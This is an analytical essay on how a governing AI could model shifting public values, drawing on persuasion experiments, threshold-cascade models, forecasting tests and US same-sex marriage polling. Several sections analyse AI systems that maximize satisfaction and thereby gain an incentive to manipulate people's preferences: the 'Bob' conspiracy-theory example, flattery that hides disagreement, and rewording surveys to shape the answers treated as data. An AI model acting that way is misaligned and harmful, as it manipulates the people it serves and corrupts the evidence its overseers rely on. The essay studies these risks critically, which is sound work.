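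The fourth experiment tested whether people would also act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

### How much of the shift lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later, most of the change in opinion had disappeared. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision that participants made roughly four and a half months later.

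*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. In the journal version, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained after one month. An effect that kept fading at that rate would be undetectable well before ten months. The two-part response suggested earlier for protests fits better. If 14% of a shift lasts and the rest halves every two and a half weeks, about 40% of the shift remains after one month and 14% after ten.

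These figures are only a rough guide, because the experiments differed in their issues and participants. The 1.9-point estimate also has a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share that lasts could be from about 3% to 26%.

The effect of a conversation with AI may also depend on its subject. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months. But *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that one conversation with a chatbot changed partisans' views only briefly.

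Two small studies report lasting shifts in moral judgment after conversations with AI. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after arguments for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after arguments for strictness, and both shifts were still there two weeks later. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who had talked with an AI that reasoned from moral duties still leaned toward that view after two weeks, though the shift had partly faded.

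The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' study always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme first answers tend to drift anyway. This drift would be hard to see in the comparison scenarios, because their average answer was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but the study is small and two weeks is a short time. Judgments of a few scenarios are also weak evidence of a change in values.

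A citizen might talk with a government's AI every week, but most experiments test a single conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some data on repeated conversations, from people who discussed one topic with an AI model several times over four weeks. If the lasting 1.9 points from each conversation added up, ten conversations would move agreement by 19 points, but if later conversations only repeated the first, they would add almost nothing. Until researchers measure the effect of repeated conversations over months, a model should allow for both possibilities.

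An AI system can also influence people without arguing. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less and became less polarized. They also note that people favor a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the two figures give the same information. A governing AI that chose how to word its own surveys could therefore influence the answers it treated as data.

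### Making values part of the decision

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to represent such influence. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step. This description lists the situations the system can face, the actions it can take, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function that scores the results. The reward function stays the same throughout, so the standard Markov decision process is another fixed-preference model.

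Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set of possible states of mind. Each state of mind, θ, covers a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function, Rθ. The rule of change is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of reaching situation s′ and state of mind θ′ when the system takes action a in situation s and the current state of mind is θ. Because the action affects θ′, what the system does now affects how people will judge it later. Carroll and colleagues describe one person at a time, but suggest that θ could also stand for the combined preferences of a group. For a governing AI, θ would include the public's values.

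When policies can change what people want, the same policy can be best under one state of mind and worst under another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every state of mind that people could reach. Even exact knowledge of what people want and how each action would change them doesn't remove this ambiguity.

### Why satisfaction can be a dangerous target

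Their simplest example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. The table gives the total score for always showing him conspiracy theories, depending on which version of Bob does the scoring.

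| Number of steps | Bob's view at each step | Bob's original view | Bob's final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead, while one that scores outcomes only by his final view will convert him even if it plans a single step ahead. Both will do this without any intent to deceive him, because changing Bob is the action with the highest score.

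A government could face the same incentive with an ordinary service. Suppose a housing agency can spend its budget either on faster repairs or on persuading tenants that long waits are normal. In this invented example, repairs would raise tenants' satisfaction by 5 points every year. Persuasion would annoy tenants and lower satisfaction by 10 points in the first year, but raise it by 10 points in every later year. Over three years, repairs score 15 and persuasion scores 10. Over five years, repairs score 25 and persuasion scores 30, even though persuasion leaves the homes no better than before.

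Planning only a short way ahead would remove this incentive, but it can create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of misleading headlines, which attract clicks now but later reduce readers' trust in the website. A system that plans only one step ahead will publish them, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple case where influence is permanent and influenced people are more satisfied on average, a system that maximizes satisfaction will always influence people if its horizon is long enough.

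To say that a system influenced someone, an analyst has to know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with a policy of inaction. That baseline is harder to define for a government, because keeping an old law in force also affects what people consider normal. An agency could introduce a program in a randomly chosen half of its districts first and compare them with the other half. National laws and news coverage reach every district, so this method would miss part of the influence.

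### Personal assistants and value lock-in

Serving people's original values seems to remove the incentive to change them, but it can cause value lock-in, in which a system holds people to values they would otherwise have given up. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing them to him. Asking him again may not help, since he will probably ask for more of the same.

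Tomašev and colleagues study a gentler form of lock-in, in which a personal assistant simply stays faithful to an outdated picture of its user. Earlier, the measure of interest was how far the assistant's estimate trails the user. Here it is how far the user trails a changing environment. The environment, E, stands for the values that would best suit current conditions, V for the user's values and M for the assistant's estimate of them:

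rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

AI influence, α, is how strongly the assistant pulls its user toward M. The human learning rate, w, is how quickly people adapt to new conditions, and λ is the AI learning rate.

Suppose the environment changes at a steady speed v. In the end, the user changes at that speed too, and the assistant trails the user by v/λ, as before. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by αv/λ at every step. To keep up, the user's own learning has to supply v and also make up for this pull:

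w × gap = v + αv/λ

gap between user and environment = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

With λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, people trail the environment by 20 times its speed without AI influence, and by 40 times its speed when α = 0.1. The table keeps w at 0.05 and varies λ and α.

| AI influence α | AI learning rate λ | User trails environment by | Assistant trails user by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20v | 10v |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40v | 10v |
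| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120v | 10v |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24v | 2v |

The match between assistant and user, shown in the last column, is a misleading way to judge an assistant. It is equally good in the first three rows, although people in the third row are six times as far behind their circumstances as people in the first. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because users keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both fall behind. Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding what disagreement there is. As the last row shows, an assistant that learns faster reduces the user's lag a great deal, but it can't bring the lag below 20v, which comes from the user's own slow learning.

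A government that follows public opinion can add to the delay. In an extension of the model, outside forces push the environment forward, while institutions pull it back toward the public's current values at rate κ. The speed of change then falls to

v = (speed without the institutional pull) ÷ [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

If κ is 0.05 and the other numbers are as before, change happens at half its original speed without AI influence and at a third of its original speed when α is 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. An analyst who saw only the slow change might conclude that the public had little desire for faster change.

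All of this assumes that each environment has a best set of values and that people are worse off whenever their own values lag behind it. That is reasonable for some skills and habits, but for moral questions it assumes an answer to the very question in dispute. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the environment could also change in a harmful direction, for example toward weaker protection of human rights. They accept that loyalty to older values might then protect people, yet their equations would treat that loyalty as a failure to adapt.

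The model also has no births or deaths, so it leaves out value change through generational replacement. Nobody has measured α. The persuasion experiments don't measure it, because their AI argued for an assigned position, while the assistant in this model pulls people toward their own past values. The formula is most useful as a warning that an AI system can satisfy each user and still slow change in the public's values.

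### Choosing which values to serve

If values change, a government has to decide whether to serve people's original values, their current ones, the ones they will probably have later, or some mixture. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets.

| What the system aims for | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the values people then hold | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
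| Satisfaction by people's final values | Rewards any influence that people end up approving |
| Satisfaction by people's initial values | Can lock people into those values |
| Satisfaction by the values people would have had without the system | Can't credit the system with helping people improve on that course, and may still reward influence |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with a ban on influence | Often permits little except inaction |
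| Satisfaction at the next step only | Can still reward quick influence, such as misleading headlines |
| Satisfaction by one set of values that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose the values, and serving them can still change people |
| An improvement on inaction by every set of values people could reach | Often permits only inaction |

They find that every target either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. Even an assistant that serves a person's initial values can change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes, and keeps him there because his earlier self wanted it.

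The last target in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows influence only if nobody's past, present or possible future self would rather the system had done nothing. This suits a tutor or a therapist better than a government, since almost any law is worse than the status quo by some set of values that the public could come to hold. The rule would have blocked the legalization of same-sex marriage for as long as the public could have come to oppose it, and that inaction would have harmed the couples who could not marry.

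The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes, as Tomašev and colleagues summarize it, that a person whose values change should make decisions using a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. An AI system would give all the weight to past selves if it learned only from old data, or to future selves if it acted only on forecasts.

The weights given to past, present and future values matter a great deal when a policy changes what people will value. Suppose one policy leaves people's values alone and scores 6 out of 10 by past, present and future values. Another scores 3 by past and present values, but changes people so thoroughly that their future selves give it 10. The second policy scores 5.1 overall if future values get 30% of the weight and 6.5 if they get 50%, and it beats the first whenever that weight is above about 43%. A government could apply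 Pettigrew's idea more safely by scoring both policies with the future values it would expect people to have if it adopted neither, although that would also ignore any real improvement a policy made in people's judgment.

### Limits based on what people endorse

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will influence people whatever their designers intend. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of people's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change those people. One limit is on conflict between a person's layers of preference. A system would break this limit by catering to someone's short-term wants in ways that kept undermining that person's values. For each step, the designer measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do, adds up the results, and rejects any policy whose total exceeds a set tolerance.

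Another limit is reflective endorsement. Looking back over the whole period, people should not wish that the system had taken a readily available alternative. In symbols, the requirement is

D(τ; θT) ≤ ε

where τ is everything that happened, θT is the person's state of mind at the end, D is the dissatisfaction that person feels when looking back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will accept.

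Reflective endorsement deals with policies that people enjoy at the time and later regret. But the system can also influence people's later values, θT, so a policy that changed people until they approved of the change would pass. Bob, for example, has no complaint once he has been converted. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and reflective endorsement doesn't work without them. A government could also describe the change in advance to the people it would affect, and ask similar people outside the program whether they approve. If only those who had been through the program approved, their approval would be weak evidence in its favor.

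Kanwal and Tran also distinguish what the AI system does, which it learns for itself, from how it presents information and asks for answers, which designers and institutions set. For a governing AI, this suggests that an independent body should control the wording of surveys and public messages, so that the system can't improve its results by changing the questions.

### Acting on a forecast

A forecast that the public will come to value something doesn't justify bringing the change about or acting as if it had already happened. Many people who supported same-sex marriage when it was unpopular argued that couples deserve equal treatment, and that argument didn't depend on how many others would later agree. A forecast of growing hostility to immigrants would likewise be no reason to restrict their rights, though it could be a reason to protect those rights sooner.

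Forecasts can also help cause what they predict. In Tankard and Paluck's experiment, reading only a prediction of a ruling changed both what people thought others believed and what they believed themselves. A governing AI that announced where opinion was heading could cause part of the shift it predicted, just as the poll in the color experiment led most societies to abandon the old norm. Its forecasting record would then overstate how well it understood the public.

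The model should therefore produce at least two forecasts for every major decision, one with the planned law or campaign and one without it. Suppose 45% of the public supports a measure now, and the model forecasts 47% support in five years without a campaign and 55% with one. The 55% includes the campaign's expected effect on opinion, so the government can't cite it as public consent to the campaign.

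## Combining the mechanisms in one model

To forecast opinion with and without a planned law, a governing AI needs all the mechanisms in one model, because each can change how much the others matter. For example, a protest against a norm may achieve little while few people privately agree with the protesters, but the same protest might end the norm thirty years later, after generational replacement has raised private support.

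### What the model has to track

| Mechanism | What the model tracks | How it changes | Data that inform it | What goes wrong if it is treated as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generational replacement | Private support in each birth cohort, and each cohort's share of adults | Slowly, as cohorts die out and come of age | Population projections, large repeated surveys | A predictable trend comes as a surprise |
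| Norm cascade | Private views, public speech and the perceived norm | Speech within weeks, private views more slowly | Anonymous surveys, list experiments, paid guesses about others | A sudden change in speech looks like a change in values |
| Committed minority | The share who never give up, and everyone else's thresholds | Through recruitment, and as thresholds drift | Repeated threshold surveys, choices with real stakes | A group passes the tipping point unnoticed |
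| Contact | Who meets whom, and in what role | With housing, schools and workplaces | Local records, randomized experiments | Decades of small effects in one direction go uncounted |
| Protest and moral shock | A fading and a lasting effect for each group | Within days, then over months | Weekly surveys already running | A stable average hides a lasting split |
| Policy and AI influence | Laws, campaigns and the system's own messages | When the government acts | Programs introduced in some districts first | The government mistakes its own influence for consent |

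Unstable answers have no row because the model treats them as noise in the observations.

### Private views, perceived norms and speech

The model divides the public into groups by birth cohort and by anything else that affects how people respond, such as party. Each group has an average private view, v, measured in standard deviations from the point at which a person would support the change. If views follow a bell curve, half of a group supports the change when v is 0, and about 40% does when v is −0.25. Each year,

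v(next year) = v + contact + shocks + policy + random change

Any of these terms can be negative. After a protest that wins people over, for example, the shock term is positive in the first year and negative in the second, as part of the effect fades. Private support in the whole country is

s = sum over all groups of (group's share of adults) × (share of the group in support)

Generational replacement changes the first factor.

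The perceived norm, n, moves toward the level of support that people see around them, m, which depends on public speech, published polls and court rulings:

n(next round) = n + k(m − n)

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly people revise their guesses. Public speech in favor of the change, x, then depends on private support and the perceived norm within the group:

x(next round) = s × [a + (1 − a) × F(n)]

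Here, a is the share of supporters who speak regardless of what others do, and F(n) is the share of the remaining supporters whose threshold is n or lower.

*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides the equation from which the speech equation is adapted. It separates people who will certainly act, people who will act if enough others do, and people who never will. With the thresholds that researchers usually assume, Granovetter's original model tends to predict that almost nobody acts or that everybody does. The refined model allows participation to settle in between. It also lets an analyst measure F once and then vary the sizes of the three groups, so the analyst doesn't need a new survey of thresholds when replacement changes s or when a protest that emboldens people changes a.

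Wiedermann and colleagues expect thresholds to change over years or decades, people's willingness to act over months or years, and behavior over days or months. A model could therefore update speech every week and thresholds once a year.

Thresholds also depend on whom people know. Wiedermann and colleagues simulated networks of 100,000 people with an average of ten contacts each, and gave everyone who was open to acting the same rule, such as joining once more than half of their contacts had. People's thresholds, measured as a share of the whole population, still varied widely because some had many early participants among their contacts and others had none. Someone may therefore join late because they are far from the early participants in the network, even if they are no more reluctant than anyone else. A housing policy that changed who meets whom could change F without changing anyone's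 views.

The speech equation assumes that only supporters speak in favor and that they say what they think. In Kuran's theory, some opponents also pretend to agree once the change is popular. Other people exaggerate views they do hold, and in a survey described in *Silence and Noise* (2026), 29% of participants said they do this on social media. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that exaggeration can be a bargaining move. Posts can therefore overstate or understate private support, and the model needs an estimate of both errors.

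Speech can change private views too. *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (2026) describes a model in which a person sometimes copies a neighbor's public opinion, sometimes voices her private one, and sometimes comes to believe what she has been saying. Tomašev and colleagues model social influence with a term that pulls each person toward the average of her neighbors. By their equations, two linked people whose circumstances favor values of +1 and −1 end up at +⅓ and −⅓ when social influence is as strong as individual learning. A model with a strong pull of this kind would wrongly predict agreement between groups that are moving apart, as liberals and conservatives did after the George Floyd protests.

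### Estimating private views in small groups

Ten cohorts divided into four groups each make 40 groups. A survey of 1,000 people has about 25 in each, which gives a margin of error of around 20 points. Pollsters handle such small samples with multilevel regression and poststratification. They fit a model that predicts the opinion of each type of person partly from the answers of similar groups, then weight the predictions by census counts.

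Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) usually handles one question at a time. *Multivariate MRP* (Goplerud and Auslen, 2025) extends it to several questions together, so an analyst can estimate how many people in each place hold a particular combination of views. When the paper estimated US opinion by party, adding data on earlier party identification in each area improved the results considerably. A governing AI could use the same method to estimate how many people privately support a reform but think most others oppose it.

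The model must also record each survey's interview method. *Co-evolving networks for opinion and social dynamics in agent-based models* (2024) points out that the General Social Survey switched from face-to-face to web interviews in 2021. People may answer a sensitive question differently when no interviewer is present, and a model without a term for the interview method would count the difference as a change in values.

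### Replacement and speech in an invented public

This example keeps only private support and speech. A tenth of supporters always speak. The rest join in proportion to the share of the public already speaking, until all of them speak when that share reaches 45%. Everyone can see how many people are speaking, so the perceived norm equals x, and

next x = s × (0.1 + 0.9 × min(1, x/0.45))

Suppose s is 40%. Then the people who always speak are 4% of the public. Some others hear them and join in, and speech rises to 7.2%, then 9.8%, and settles at 20%. Each added point of speech brings in 0.8 points, those bring in 0.64 more, and so on, so the 4% is multiplied by five. The multiplier is 1/(1 − 2s), which grows quickly as s approaches 45%.

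| Private support | Always speak, as a share of the public | Multiplier | Speech settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0% | 2.5 | 7.5% |
| 35% | 3.5% | 3.3 | 11.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5 | 20% |
| 45% | 4.5% | 10 | 45% |

If replacement raises private support by half a point a year, moving from the first row to the last takes thirty years. The level at which speech settles rises by 12.5 points in the first twenty years and by 25 in the last ten. At year twenty, an analyst with data only on speech would have seen a rise of 4.2 points in the first decade and 8.3 in the second. Forecasting another rise of 8.3 points would give 28% for year thirty, and forecasting a rise twice as large would give 37%. Both are well below the model's 45%, even though private support rises at the same pace throughout.

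A forecast can be imprecise even when its equation is right. If a survey puts private support at 42% with a margin of error of 3 points, the share of people who voice support publicly could settle anywhere from 18% to 45%, so the middle estimate of 26% is little help in predicting the outcome.

### A protest that emboldens and one that persuades

Now suppose a protest occurs when private support is 40% and speech has settled at 20%. If the protest only emboldens people, doubling the share of supporters who always speak from a tenth to a fifth, speech rises to only about 28%, because fewer supporters are left for others to draw in. If the protest instead persuades another 5% of the public and emboldens nobody, speech rises to 45%.

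| Rounds after the protest | Speech if it emboldens | Speech if it persuades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Eventually | 27.7% | 45% |

For three rounds, the two cases differ by less than two points, which is within the margin of error of almost three points for a survey of 1,000 people. An anonymous survey of private views would do better, because it would show 40% in one case and 45% in the other. The second change is also slow. If a round is a month, speech takes more than two and a half years to come within a point of 45%.

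In this example, speech returns to 20% if the protest's effect wears off, but with other thresholds it might not. Suppose the remaining supporters all stay silent until 10% of the public is speaking, and all speak once 30% is. With private support at 40%, speech can stay at either 4% or 40%. A protest that briefly pushed speech above 17.5% would send it to 40%, and it would stay high unless private support fell below 30%. Wiedermann and colleagues find the same kind of persistence in their model. A short protest can therefore have a permanent effect on speech even if its effect on private views fades completely.

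Near such a tipping point, chance can decide the outcome. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) analyzes a threshold model in which, without chance, participation would stop at a quarter of the population. With chance included, average participation at the tipping point is five-eighths, which is what would result if half of the populations stopped at a quarter and the other half reached full participation.

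### When different publics sound the same

The protest example started from a known level of private support, but an agency that records only speech doesn't know that level. In these three invented publics, 20% of people speak in favor of a change, and the thresholds are the same as in the main example.

| Private support | Share of supporters who always speak | Speech now | Speech if private support rises by 5 points |
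|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 20% | 26% |
| 35% | 23% | 20% | 29% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 45% |

If what people say stays steady, the agency can't use it to tell the three publics apart, however many people it records. The first public has outspoken supporters and the third has cautious ones, and only the third is close to a large change.

Bursztyn and colleagues measured both private and public behavior in a later version of their donation experiment. In 2018, they recruited 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh area and offered each a dollar for authorizing a donation to an anti-immigration organization. They told half that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016 and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the city's county, and both statements were true.

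| What participants heard | Donated anonymously | Donated when others might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

As in 2016, news of Trump's popularity raised public donations but not anonymous ones. People who heard about Trump's win also estimated that more local voters held anti-immigrant views, 50% compared with 43%. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that each extra point in this perceived norm raised public donations by 2.3 points. They asked about the norm after the donation, so some people may have adjusted their estimate to justify their choice. Still, researchers can use an experiment like this to estimate the link between the perceived norm and speech directly, which they can't do with a series of public statements.

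How quickly speech recovers from a disturbance is a further clue. If an event briefly raises speech in the three publics, 1% of the increase remains after five rounds in the first, 8% in the second and 33% in the third. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes slower recovery and growing fluctuations as possible early warnings in many complex systems.

Scientists have tested such warnings most in lakes, with mixed results. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the signals appeared more than a year before a lake's food web finished changing. In five natural lakes, the signals often appeared but agreed poorly with one another. Public speech would be harder to interpret, because a slow return to normal might only mean that the event stayed in the news.

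Researchers who estimate such models call a parameter structurally identifiable if perfect data would reveal it, and practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data they actually have would. In the three publics, steady speech doesn't make the parameters structurally identifiable. Recovery speeds would if the analyst knew the thresholds, but they usually wouldn't make the parameters practically identifiable. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) finds that estimating several parameters together can go wrong even in a very simple model, in which people influence each other only if their opinions are already close.

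The shape of an adoption curve is also a poor guide to its cause. Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, simulated a new norm that offered some advantage over an old one, and varied how often people simply copied their neighbors. In more conformist societies, the norm took longer to reach a critical mass and then less time to reach everyone else. A slow start could therefore mean a norm has little appeal, or that it is spreading through a conformist public and will soon speed up. Adding some links between distant people in the network sped up the norm's spread, but when its advantage was modest, adding too many slowed it down.

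The cause of a familiar pattern can also change. White residents of many American neighborhoods moved out once the share of Black residents passed some level. Krueger and colleagues report that this level differed between cities and was related to white residents' racial attitudes. Between 1970 and 2010, the link with attitudes weakened and access to housing elsewhere came to matter more. A model fitted to the early decades would have overstated the role of racial attitudes more and more as time went on.

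Records of individuals can help distinguish the mechanisms. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) tries to separate people who adopt a behavior after a single contact, people who wait until enough of their contacts have adopted it, and people who adopt it on their own. This requires knowing which of each person's contacts had already adopted the behavior. A government that collected such data on political speech would give people a new reason to hide their views, so a small panel of volunteers run by an independent body would be a better source.

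### The case for a simpler model

The full model has 320 unknowns for one issue, eight for each of the 40 groups: a starting view, a share of supporters who always speak, two numbers to describe the group's thresholds, an effect of contact, and three numbers for its response to a shock. Twenty yearly surveys of 1,000 people would supply 800 group averages, each based on about 25 people, and most of these averages would give no information about thresholds or contact. The analyst can assume that similar groups share the same numbers, but then the results depend partly on that assumption.

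Models of social influence also have a poor record against simple alternatives. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four of them to earlier rounds of the European Social Survey, which takes place every two years, and used each to predict later rounds. They chose six series in which opinion had changed a fair amount, including trust in other people in Hungary and attitudes to immigration in Britain. Their score was

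1 − (model's error ÷ error from assuming no change)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than assuming no change scores 0. The scores clustered around 0. The fitting procedure had mostly switched social influence off, for instance by letting almost nobody interact. The procedure generally worked on artificial data that the models had produced, so it was not the main problem.

This result is a strong reason not to add social influence to a model by default. It is weaker evidence against the structure proposed here, because the four models mainly describe how people's opinions affect one another and leave out cohorts and outside shocks. Assuming no change is also hard to beat over two years, when most opinions barely move, but it would miss the entire trend over thirty years of steady cohort replacement.

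Complex models have had little or no advantage over simple ones in other kinds of forecasting too. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) found that, for the typical outcome, complex models predicted only slightly better than a simple procedure. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), an average of two standard time-series methods clearly outperformed a neural network. It also beat the average human forecaster, but not the best method of combining many people's forecasts.

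In calm periods, a fast-updating estimate may be all a government needs. The learning-rate rule described earlier is what forecasters call simple exponential smoothing. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), it suits a series that varies around a steady level but forecasts badly when there is a trend, and a version called Holt's method adds a term for the trend. In the invented public, private support rises by half a point a year. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a yearly anonymous survey, even the simple rule would lag by less than two points, which is within the survey's margin of error. The full model would add little to an estimate of current private views. It would be more useful for forecasting speech and for comparing what would happen with and without a policy.

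Elections and open dissent can work without forecasts. A secret ballot lets people act on their private views, and Bursztyn and colleagues describe elections as a way of combining those views into public information. Strikes, complaints and public meetings also reveal which problems people care about most, which a yes-or-no survey question doesn't measure. A government that changes course after losing a vote doesn't have to know whether it lost its majority through replacement or persuasion. But an election usually combines many issues in one choice and may come only every few years. The result can also change the perceived norm, as it did in Pittsburgh. Dissent is informative only where people can speak without being punished.

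The choice between these methods depends mainly on the decision. For parking fees or library hours, which a city can easily change back, a yearly survey and a fast-updating estimate are enough. A dispute over values that the public can settle by voting should go to a vote, however good the model is, because a forecast of the public's choice is not the same as its consent.

The full model is worth building when a decision will last for decades, when the policy itself may change people's views, or when anonymous answers differ sharply from public ones. A city planning housing that will stand for fifty years can't wait for each election to correct its mistakes. Even then, it could start by modeling cohorts, private support and speech, and add contact or shocks only when it has the data to estimate their effects. If two versions of the model fit the past equally well but predict different effects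 for the plan, the city could try the plan in a few randomly chosen districts before building everywhere.

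## Testing the model against past changes

A model with enough adjustable numbers can match every past survey and still forecast badly. To test its forecasts, an analyst fits it to the surveys up to a cutoff date, uses it to forecast the later ones and measures the errors. Repeating this with many cutoffs and many issues shows whether a good result was luck. The analyst also has to keep later knowledge out of the design, because adding a mechanism known to have mattered after the cutoff gives the model information that a real forecast would lack.

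The test should compare the model's forecasts with those of three simpler models. One forecasts no change from the latest survey, and another extends the past trend in a straight line. The third assumes that nobody changes their mind, so opinion moves only as younger generations replace older ones. If the full model's forecasts aren't more accurate than these, a government has no reason to trust its extra mechanisms.

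### Same-sex marriage as a test case

American opinion on same-sex marriage is a hard test because it moved in one direction for decades and then reversed. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and fell to 65% by May 2026. The table shows what each rival would have forecast from two cutoffs. The trend-line forecast extends a line through the first and last surveys before the cutoff. The cohort-replacement forecast adds half a percentage point a year, roughly the rate that Kranjac and Wagmiller found for a related question.

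| Forecast | For 2022, from data to 2004 | For 2026, from data to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 42% | 71% |
| Straight trend | 76% | 78% |
| Cohort replacement alone | 51% | 73% |
| Actual support | 71% | 65% |

For the rise, the no-change forecast is off by 29 points, the cohort-replacement forecast by 20, and the straight-trend forecast by 5. For the fall, the straight-trend forecast is the least accurate, off by 13 points, and the no-change forecast is the most accurate, off by 6. None of the three methods predicts a fall.

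The straight trend's success on the rise also depends on the choice of cutoff, because a trend line works only while opinion keeps moving in the same direction. According to Rosenfeld, the share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" rose from 74% in 1980 to 77% in 1991, then fell to 66% by 1993. A trend fitted to the 1980s would have forecast growing disapproval just as disapproval began to fall. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the General Social Survey through 2024, allows for differences between cohorts and finds that opposition to same-sex relations rose until about 1990, fell for three decades and rose again from 2020.

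### How unusual the rise was

Rosenfeld compared how fast opinion changed on 483 questions from the General Social Survey. The median question moved by 0.24 points a year, and 95% of them moved by less than 0.97. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points a year. By 2008 its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums, and many scholars thought that pressing for same-sex marriage would do more harm than good. Their pessimism was reasonable, because a forecast of little change would have been about right for most of the other 482 questions.

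*An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) explains that between 2006 and 2018 the survey accidentally left the word "should" out of its question on same-sex marriage. The altered question asked whether same-sex couples "have the right" to marry, so after 2015 someone could agree simply because that was the law. Among answers to the original wording alone, support rose by 1.67 points a year from 1988 to 2022, which is still exceptionally fast.

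Recorded support dropped from 67.6% in 2018 to 64.4% in 2021, when the survey restored the word "should" and also changed its interview method. A model that did not account for either change would have shown a fall while Gallup's figure was still close to its peak. A fair test of a forecast made in 2017 would also have to use the faulty figures, since nobody knew about the mistake then.

### A fall that the national average hid

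National support for same-sex marriage stayed between 68% and 71% from 2021 to 2025, but Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* reports that the gap between the parties widened over the same period.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71% | 55% | 73% | 87% |
| 2024 | 69% | 46% | 74% | 83% |
| 2025 | 68% | 41% | 76% | 88% |
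| 2026 | 65% | 37% | 67% | 87% |

*Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that the 2026 poll reached 1,001 adults and had a margin of error of 4 points. The margin on a change between two such polls is almost 6 points, so the national fall only just exceeds it. The fall among Republicans is clearer. If each poll included about 300 Republicans, the margin on a change among them would be around 10 points. The 9-point drop by 2024 could therefore have been chance, but the 14-point drop by 2025 probably was not. A model that tracked parties separately could have detected the fall in support a year before one that tracked only the national average.

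Gallup interviews different people each year, so some of the Republican fall could come from supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party. Such moves can't explain why national support fell too. Republicans may also have become more willing to voice opposition they already felt. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) provides some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. It uses tests that 2.5 million Americans took on a public website from 2021 to 2024. Among conservatives, self-reported anti-gay bias rose by 35%, and implicit bias, which is harder to disguise, rose by 17%. The website's users are volunteers, mostly women with some college education, and weighting can only partly correct for that.

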